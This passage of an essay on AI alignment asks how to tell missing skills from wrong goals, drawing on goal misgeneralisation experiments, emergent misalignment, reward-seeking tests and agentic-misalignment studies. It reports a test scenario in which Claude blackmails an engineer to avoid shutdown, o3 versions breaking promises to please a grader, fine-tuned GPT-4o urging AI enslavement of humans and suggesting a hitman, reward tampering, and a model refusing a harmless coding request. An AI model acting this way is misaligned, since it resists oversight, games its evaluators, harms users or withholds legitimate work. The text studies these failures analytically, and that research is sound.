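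The experiments in *Bits That Count* support this reasoning. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and in many cases one example produced most of the improvement. Controlled experiments tied the difference to what the models already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. It is hard to see how so few parameters could hold a whole new skill.

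This makes the Codex criterion look too loose, because pre-training uses so much data that a developer could teach a model something new with "much less". But the information measure doesn't provide a sharp boundary either, and its value depends on the training method.

A single example may also help by showing the model which kind of answer the user wants, which has little to do with skill. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. A model that gave the wrong kind of answer before seeing an example could do the arithmetic but had no way to distinguish which kind the user wanted, so it doesn't meet the second half of the Codex definition and doesn't count as misaligned. Similarly, a model may seem to get better at maths when it has only learned to write its answers in the format the grader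 accepts.

### Which skill is under test?

Most tasks need several skills, and a system can have some of them without the others. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, separates them by measuring a skill three times: with correct results from the earlier steps, with no results, and with wrong results. For example, a model asked how much sales rose between two bars on a chart might subtract perfectly when given the two figures but be unable to read them off the chart. A tester who looked only at subtraction would wrongly conclude that the model could have answered the question.

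The coding assistant raises the same problem. Suppose engineers test it after it deletes the files and find the following.

| Skill tested | Result | Verdict under Leike's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving files | It succeeds whenever a user says "archive" | Alignment failure |
| Interpreting "clear out" | When asked what the phrase might mean, it mentions archiving | Alignment failure |
| Noticing unprompted that the instruction is ambiguous | It never does so | Capability failure |

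All three results can be true of the same assistant. One could argue that it is misaligned because a system that cared what its user wanted would have stopped to consider the possible meanings. But people have to learn to do this. A new employee who doesn't think of the ambiguity while working, but can explain it when asked, seems inexperienced rather than disloyal.

Both sides can accept every result in the table, so more elicitation won't settle their disagreement, which is about what counts as a skill. If noticing uncertainty, checking one's work and inferring what people want all count, a failure is misalignment only when the system noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. If none of them count, nearly every mistake by a highly capable system is misalignment.

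The dispute covers many real failures, because language models often have information that they don't use. According to research cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), models can often estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right. Yet a model may not abstain when it is unsure, and an agent may admit that it left work unfinished only when someone asks. The way researchers test a model also affects what they find. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses how models perform differently when researchers ask them whether a sentence is grammatical than when researchers look directly at the probabilities the models give to sentences. It adds that a high score doesn't prove competence, since a model may be relying on shallow shortcuts.

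Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest part of an answer. They argue that a test is better evidence of an ability if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the system. Users of a coding assistant don't normally ask it what their instructions mean, so the bottom row of the table best predicts what it will do for them. The middle row is still useful to a developer, because it shows that the assistant already has knowledge that further training could teach it to apply.

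### Able but unreliable systems

Suppose the assistant now understands "clear out the old results" but still deletes the files 5 times in 100, though it could have archived them each time. Taken literally, Leike's scheme implies that all five deletions are alignment failures, as is every other slip by a system that usually succeeds. This is strange, because a violinist who plays an occasional wrong note is able to play the piece and is trying to.

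Harding and Sharadin's account of capability avoids this. Roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Since "reliably" doesn't mean "always", a system can have a capability, try to use it and fail. But this definition relies on the idea of "trying", which Leike's scheme had seemed to make unnecessary.

The scheme can still work if "as well as it could" refers to a success rate. Suppose the assistant succeeds 95 times out of 100 under the best conditions anyone has found, but only 60 times in ordinary use. Five of its 40 failures in ordinary use then reflect the limits of its capability, and the other 35 are the alignment gap. The Codex experiment measured a gap of this kind. The gap is a property of the whole set of attempts and doesn't show which failures better conditions would have prevented. If better conditions never turn a success into a failure, there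 is an 88% chance (35 in 40) that they would have prevented a failure picked at random.

Even then, the gap may have nothing to do with what the system is aiming at. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. Suppose the assistant's success rate fell from 95 to 60 percent because an operator set the temperature too high. The assistant can still do the task and can still tell what the user wants, so it meets the Codex conditions for intent misalignment. But the extra failures come from the added randomness.

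Harding and Sharadin treat the procedure for choosing words as part of the background conditions, not as part of the model. That would put the blame on the operator. They also say that the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention. A customer who has lost files will probably draw it around the whole product. Wherever the boundary is drawn, a gap between what a system can do and what it does is not enough to show that it has the wrong aim. Showing that takes further evidence, such as repeated runs that all go wrong in the same direction.

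## On unfamiliar inputs, does the skill fail or the goal?

An agent that does well in training can fail in two different ways when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It moved around a simulated 3D world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training it was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot.

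When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped its partner for one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner around every obstacle and kept losing points, scoring far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its losses as input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

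Getting stuck is an example of *capability misgeneralisation*, in which a system's skills break down in a new situation. Following the bad partner is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the skills still work but the system uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The agent had earned points only for the spheres, but in training, following a partner had coincided with earning those points.

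### Two definitions

The first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralisation came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimising a different reward. To make this exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

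p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

A "device" is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal. Each η is the weight given to a goal or a device before the system is observed. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average, so the system seems to be pursuing a goal other than the one its designers wanted.

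They tested this on a small grid with paths they had scripted. A path that led straight to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and it is hard to choose sensible weights for every possible goal. For their video-game agents, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour matched it.

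Shah and colleagues wanted a definition for any learning system, not just for agents that learn from rewards. Theirs has three conditions, all of which apply in the new situation:

- The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

They provisionally borrow the Codex paper's definition of capability, which includes skills a model has but does not display. Behaviour "fits" a goal if one can view it as doing some task well. The model does not need to represent the goal internally or want anything.

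The definitions differ on an agent that runs expertly to the end of a level but ignores the coin because its network can't tell coins from the background. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure unless a little fine-tuning could teach the agent to fetch coins. Their definition is looser in another respect, because it doesn't require checking whether a fixed rule would explain the behaviour equally well, so a simple reflex can count as having a goal.

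Later work has kept the condition about skill. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires the agent to be "robustly capable" in the new situation, so that lack of ability cannot explain its failure.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

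Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, then made the coin invisible as a check. The agent scored almost exactly the same, so it had probably been hitting the coin only by accident on its way to the right. In the original experiment, putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. When they trained the mouse with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, it still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

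A second maze contained no misleading location. The team rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This counts as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

The keys-and-chests game is messier. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it started trying to collect the key icons that displayed its inventory in the corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game.

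An agent that pursues keys and can't tell a key from a picture of one seems to fail in both goal and skill. It is also hard to say exactly what the agent was pursuing, since it did open some chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar task, reports difficulty defining the substitute goal and instead counts the keys the agent carries. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys had probably collected more than it needed.

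All of these agents were small, and their designers had set out to make them fail. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no examples of goal misgeneralisation outside demonstrations and no real-world harm from it.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied that 6 was 6.

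They describe Gopher as having the goal of asking at least one question before it answers. It could clearly do this sum. In another conversation, though, the expression was 6 + u, the user said that u was −4, and Gopher answered −4. That looks like an ordinary arithmetic error, so the same short experiment produced both kinds of failure.

More recent models behave in similar ways. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for prompts that trigger a model's habits in the wrong place, and tried it on models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. GPT-5.1 wrote a computer program in response to a list of plans for different kinds of weather. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless coding request that mentioned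 invoices and vouchers.

Murray and colleagues attribute these failures to the way developers assemble training data. Each batch is supposed to teach one behaviour, but it also has incidental features, such as a style of question, which the model learns to associate with that behaviour. The team traced many such failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular patterns in that data.

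Haiku could evidently do the sum, so arithmetic didn't cause the failure. But "contradict people who phrase a question like this" is a strange thing to call a goal. Murray and colleagues avoid the word and describe behaviour that the model has routed incorrectly.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) isolate the same pattern in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to imitate two characters. One answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Then they rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

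The model had not forgotten the answers. In a variation, the characters gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, and the results followed the same pattern. To be wrong in that way reliably, a model has to work out the right answer. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that the failure is "not well modeled as a capabilities failure". It isn't an obvious case of a wrong goal either. Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the model does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, and refusing every question with a B on it is about as trivial as a task can be. (The researchers built this model to fail, so it shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common.)

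### Snow and rulers

With image classifiers, it is even harder to tell whether the skill or the goal has failed. Shah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Ribeiro and others trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing training pictures so that every wolf appeared with snow. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise, so it would call a husky in snow a wolf.

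Every answer this classifier gives fits two descriptions. One is that it lacks the ability to tell wolves from huskies. The other, which Shah and colleagues suggest, is that it is excellent at detecting snow but has the wrong goal.

The formal definitions don't help much. Under Shah and colleagues' capability condition, the answer depends on how much fine-tuning the classifier needs. It has the wrong goal if a handful of new pictures would teach it to recognise wolves, and it lacks the skill if it needs thousands. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires watching an agent act over time, but a classifier only produces a label. They acknowledge that the two failures are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. They chose agents that learn from rewards because, in those agents, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to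 understanding what earns reward.

Ozy Brennan's hat-hunting drone probably contains something very like the snow classifier. By itself, a program that labels anyone in a hat a soldier is just bad at labelling pictures. In a machine that can fly, search and aim, its mistake determines the target, and the whole drone seems to have the wrong goal, though the classifier's weights could be identical in both cases. Even the CoinRun agent's failure can be described as a mistake in perception, since Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere".

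Hadshar adds that a wrong goal may itself make a system incompetent. The example is a skin-lesion classifier that learned to treat photographs with rulers in them as malignant. It may detect rulers competently, but it fails at finding tumours. Hadshar infers that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose goal is badly wrong, because it will perform badly. This is reassuring only if the developers' tests include photographs of tumours without rulers, and data held back from the training set may not contain any.

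The distinction is clearest in an agent with separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarded. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model may only help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently, so the two failures need different remedies.

In real planning agents, failures of skill and failures of goal may be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and then evaluate them. To evaluate a target, an agent must judge whether it can reach it, which takes skill. An agent that wrongly believes it can walk through a wall may choose a target it should have rejected, and then fail to reach it. Correcting that belief would reduce both kinds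 of misgeneralisation.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even when a system clearly has some goal, its behaviour may not show which one. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a traveller's past choices. It gives each flight a score:

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The traveller dislikes paying, flying at night and especially stops, with true weights of a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3. The assistant happens to find a = 1, b = −5 and c = 2, as if the traveller enjoyed paying more and flying at night. The scores for one set of flights are as follows.

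| Flight | Traveller's true score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

The first flight scores higher under both sets of weights, so the assistant predicts the traveller's choice correctly. But suppose it later has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. The true scores are −4 and −12, so the traveller would take the day flight. The assistant makes no arithmetic errors in either case, but its weights give scores of 4 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight.

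An observer could not have detected the wrong goal from the earlier bookings alone, and could tell from the bad booking alone only that something was wrong. The assistant might like expensive flights, night flights or both. Or it might have a false belief about the traveller, which is how Paul Christiano would describe the apple-buyer.

Researchers usually narrow down the possible goals by creating a situation in which those goals lead to different actions. In a normal CoinRun level, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" lead to the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, which rules out the wall as its destination.

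Agents of this type have an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how good each situation is and helps to train the actor. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the actor went right, and the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, just before passing through it. "The agent's goal" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase even for this simple system, although the actor alone determined what the agent did.

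### What the word "goal" adds

A sceptic could say that all these systems have only learned correlations. The classifier associates snow with wolves, and the CoinRun agent associates moving right with reward. If the correlation already predicts the behaviour, calling it a goal seems only to make the description more dramatic.

The sceptic is right about the snow classifier. Knowing that it labels images "wolf" when they contain snow is enough to predict everything it will do, and adding that its goal is to detect snow predicts nothing further. The CoinRun agent is different because it has to get past obstacles. Someone who knows that it is heading right can predict where it will end up in a new level without knowing which jumps it will make.

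Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of prediction on 108 maze agents. They had trained each agent to find one object, such as a red cross, or two such objects in succession. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. There were 24 objects and so 276 possible pairs. They gave each object a score s and assumed that

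P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time, or 88% of the time with a two-point lead. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

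This result supports the use of goal language, but the sceptic can also cite it. Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices from their training history, using a simple model of how much value an agent learns to attach to each shape and colour. That is very close to a list of learned correlations. The two descriptions seem compatible here. The correlations explain why red crosses attract the agent, and the goal description adds that the agent will find its way to one through an unfamiliar maze.

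With language models it is less clear that goals predict much. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe medical advice, then asked them about other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The rate of unsafe answers on medical questions predicted the rate on repair questions very well, without any assumption about the models' goals. After a standard statistical rescaling of both rates, models of different sizes and families fell roughly on one straight line.

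But researchers can only draw that line from earlier models they have already tested on both subjects, and they can't use it to predict what the same models would do if asked to manage a company's email. They could make a prediction about the email from a description such as "this model tries to harm its users", though it could easily be wrong.

The evidence so far suggests that descriptions of what a model has learned to be like are often wrong. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show one trait at a time and measured how 23 others changed. Training for cooperation, for example, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers described the experiment to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to predict the changes, and its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results.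 Repeating the same training on other models predicted the changes much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

The best evidence that a language model can pursue something comes from experiments that change its beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 were following the "grader", the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

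A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader, as one would expect if it was pursuing the grader's approval. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced about the same rate in both cases.

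These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task. Their test can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, because both would break the promise.

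## Is learning a goal itself a form of extrapolation?

An AI system that learns from examples what people want has to apply what it learned to situations the examples don't include. So does a classifier that learns to recognise wolves. If both are extrapolating, then a wrong goal and a missing skill may be the same failure with different subject matter, and there would be little reason to separate them.

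The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, defends a strong version of this view. "Value generalisation" means correctly extending human values to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before, and Armstrong thinks most known alignment failures are failures to do it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People describe their goals with concepts such as "human", "money" and "suffering".
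2. Familiar cases give these concepts their meaning. Everyone knows what "prevent human suffering" means in a hospital, but nobody can define it precisely enough to cover a computer simulation of someone's brain.
3. When the world changes, or when an AI comes to describe the world in different terms, it stops being clear what the concepts cover.
4. An AI that optimises hard will seek out these unclear cases, because there it can score well without giving people what they wanted.
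5. Alignment failures are therefore failures to extend a concept, and every method of alignment needs some way of extending concepts correctly.

Armstrong applies this to several familiar problems. Proxy gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law. Passing the tests is good evidence that a program works if a programmer was trying to write a working program, but much weaker evidence if a model was only trying to pass the tests. In reward tampering, a system gains control of the signal that scores it, so a high score no longer means that it did the task. An adversarial example is an input designed to fool a system, such as a photograph of a cat altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier label it a dog. In all three, a relationship that held in ordinary cases failed outside them.

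Designers can't easily avoid the problem by asking for something simpler. Armstrong considers an AI that is exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses its off-button. It won't stop people from pressing the button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. The designers wanted people to remain able to switch the AI off, so the AI would have to extend that idea to cases the designers never thought of.

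*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to recognising forks. A network trained on ordinary forks will probably get objects with two or six tines wrong, so developers should decide what those objects are and include them in the training data. The essay's alignment example is an otherwise flawless future version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which notices that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help or harm.

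### One problem, or one description?

Armstrong's argument convincingly shows that learning a goal from examples involves extrapolation. It is less convincing as a reason to treat wrong goals and missing skills as the same problem, because failed extrapolation also describes errors that have nothing to do with goals. An engineer whose formula works for short bridges but not for long ones has also extrapolated beyond the cases that supported it, but we wouldn't attribute that failure to wrong values. Adversarial examples often cause errors of this kind. A self-driving car may misread a doctored stop sign even though it would stop at any stop sign it recognised.

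Proxy gaming doesn't always fit the description either. Suppose a model's test score is the sum of its quality and its luck, which are independent and have the same distribution, centered on zero. By symmetry, quality accounts for half of any given score on average, so a model that scores 10 has an average quality of 5. A company that picks the top scorer and expects its quality to match its score will be disappointed on average. But a score of 2 is off by the same proportion, as was every score the company saw before, so the measure is misleading even in familiar cases.

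In reward tampering, the concept that fails to extend may be the agent's or its designers'. Suppose an agent earns points for tidying a room and later discovers how to edit the points. It may have learned to value tidiness but come to believe that a tidy room is whatever earns points. Or it may have wanted points all along, in which case it extended its own concept correctly, and its designers' belief that it cared about tidiness failed to hold in the new situation. Both can be called failures of extension, but better examples of tidy rooms would help only the agent that was trying to tidy.

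### Having the wrong concept, or never having one

Nate Soares, of MIRI, illustrates a similar point with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but it produced people who eat and have sex because they enjoy it, rather than to spread their genes. When humans became clever enough to reason about genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

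Soares thinks "misgeneralisation" is a misleading word for this. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they can't have extended it badly. To show why this matters for AI, he describes two systems that both tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles during training. One of them cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in unusual cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a separate cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance in a way that produced kind behaviour during training. When it becomes more capable, that balance breaks, and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

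The two problems need different remedies. Developers would have to make the opiate-dispensing system's concept of happiness match theirs in extreme cases, whereas they would have to get the other system to care about a single concept at all. Soares worries that people who lump these problems together will dismiss both as a lack of skill, on the grounds that a smarter AI would know what we mean by "happy". A smarter AI probably would know, and GPT-4 could already have explained why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy, but a system can have an accurate concept of happiness and still pursue something else.

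Armstrong accepts this last point and distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would think best from one that follows it. On this account, an AI that can extend values correctly is useless unless developers can also build the result into its goals. This seems to rule out merging the two problems, because if an AI can extend a concept perfectly and still not act on it, then extending the concept is only part of learning a goal.

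*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) addresses the part of learning a goal that is extrapolation. People care about far more than their actions reveal, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure, which lets an AI infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, someone who values their health probably values clean water too. This kind of inference would help Paul Christiano's apple-buyer, but it wouldn't fix an assistant that worked out H's tastes correctly and whose goal was not to satisfy them.

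The distinction is still hard to apply. Soares allows that one system could have both faults, and the two systems in the example behave identically throughout training.

### What the world corrects

Even if people learn skills and goals in the same way, a learner may have a reason to correct a mistaken skill but not a mistaken goal. Suppose a coding assistant wrongly believes that a command archives files, when it actually deletes them. The next time the assistant needs one of those files, it won't find it, and it will have a reason to work out what went wrong. Now suppose that training has made the assistant seek praise, when its developers wanted it to be useful. It flatters its users and they praise it, so from its point of view there is nothing to fix.

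Soares makes a general argument of this kind. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, because those lessons work everywhere. Soares compares this to a well that capable systems tend to slide into. But the system's goal is a "free parameter", and no similar force pulls it towards the goals its developers prefer. Soares therefore predicts that at some point AI systems' capabilities will carry over to new domains much better than their alignment does. People likewise are often eager to correct their false beliefs, but few want to stop enjoying good meals and eat only to maximise their number of descendants.

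The asymmetry is real but limited, because the world corrects a belief only if the system acts on it, and sees and cares about the result. If H politely eats the apples, the apple-buyer may go on buying them for years. The evidence that H prefers oranges also comes almost entirely from H, unlike the evidence that a command deletes files. The apple-buyer will learn from H's complaints only if it already wants to please H.

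People can also correct a system's values by training it further, but they have to notice the problem first, and they may reward the wrong thing again. A system could help by wanting to have the values its developers intended. But developers would have to instil that desire too, and they could get it wrong in the same ways.

Soares's prediction is about systems much more capable than today's and is hard to test. Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late.

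The asymmetry suggests testing present-day failures by telling the system the truth and seeing whether its behavior changes. The apple-buyer would switch to oranges, whereas people who learn about evolution keep using condoms. Codex improved only a little when researchers told it to write correct code, which makes it less likely that it had simply misunderstood what the user wanted. This doesn't prove that Codex had a different goal, since it may also have been bad at following instructions.

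### When bad training spreads

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and others, 2025) reported that training a language model to write insecure code made it behave badly in areas unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. When they asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user fed up with her husband consider hiring a hitman.

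A lack of skill doesn't explain this well. The researchers filtered out incoherent answers, and the effect was stronger in more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1 and almost disappearing in weaker ones. The most informative result comes from a control experiment in which the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for teaching, for instance. Training on the same code then did not produce similar misalignment. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

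The model clearly extrapolated something other than a skill, but it is less clear that this was a goal. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. That fits their evidence, because advice to hire a hitman and praise for Nazi ideology don't serve any obvious common purpose. They cite other research that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code strengthened and unrelated questions then triggered. A persona can be harmful without aiming at any particular outcome. The model still looks misaligned on Christiano's definition, because it doesn't seem to be trying to do what its users want.

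The spread is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity when it read a question, recorded before the narrow training, partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question's format resembled the training data. Both findings support the comparison with forks, because what a model learns from one case spreads more to cases it already treats as similar.

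One experiment tested whether such training destroys a concept or only changes how the model uses it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama, Meta's open model, trained on risky financial advice. The training raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a pattern of activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one as it wrote. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4% and reduced misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

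*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* concludes that the bad training left the model's representation of honesty in place. This is some evidence for Soares's claim that having a concept differs from acting on it. But steering made the model more honest than it had been before that training, so it didn't simply restore a lost motive. It also removed only about half of the extra misaligned answers.

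A subtler case comes from Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiments. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its maker, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The estimates alone can't show whether the model favours its maker or has learned an association between Anthropic and good news.

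### When good training spreads

The interview summary also raises the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which narrow training in good behaviour spreads as well. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied "agentic misalignment", their term for a model doing something seriously wrong while acting by itself in a fictional dilemma. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it blackmails him.

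They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Then they tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. These looked much less like the test, but they brought the rate close to zero, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the similar dilemmas needed for a comparable result. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its alignment.

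These results complicate the advice to add more edge cases. The similar dilemmas were edge cases of this kind, and showing the right action in 10,000 of them did little. An explanation of why some actions are better than others carried over best. The rate went back up to 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

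Kutasov and colleagues blame gaps in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. So when Claude 4 used tools in a dramatic story, it relied on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was specifically about blackmail.

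On this account, Claude had learned to behave well in chats but failed to extend that behaviour to new situations, so its goal was badly extended rather than wrong. But the evidence also fits a model that had learned good behaviour only as part of playing Claude and had no commitment to it in other roles. A third possibility is that the new training made the model better at recognising tests. The team used models pre-trained before these scenarios were published, so the pre-training data couldn't have included them, but a model might still detect that a situation looks contrived.

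Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that learning values is a form of extrapolation. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents that discussed how the model should behave. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. As with y = x and y = x², the examples alone didn't determine which rule the model would learn, and the earlier documents influenced the outcome. The result doesn't show that either model had a wrong goal.

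Other attempts have been less successful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on cases close to the test left broader measures of misalignment unchanged. But a narrow change alone doesn't show whether a model has adopted a value and fails to see where it applies, or has only learned what to do in certain settings.

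Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, then asked them some questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence of what it values, but these models could evidently describe the values their developers intended without reporting those values as their own.

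## Is hallucination an alignment failure?

A language model that hallucinates lacks a fact and answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

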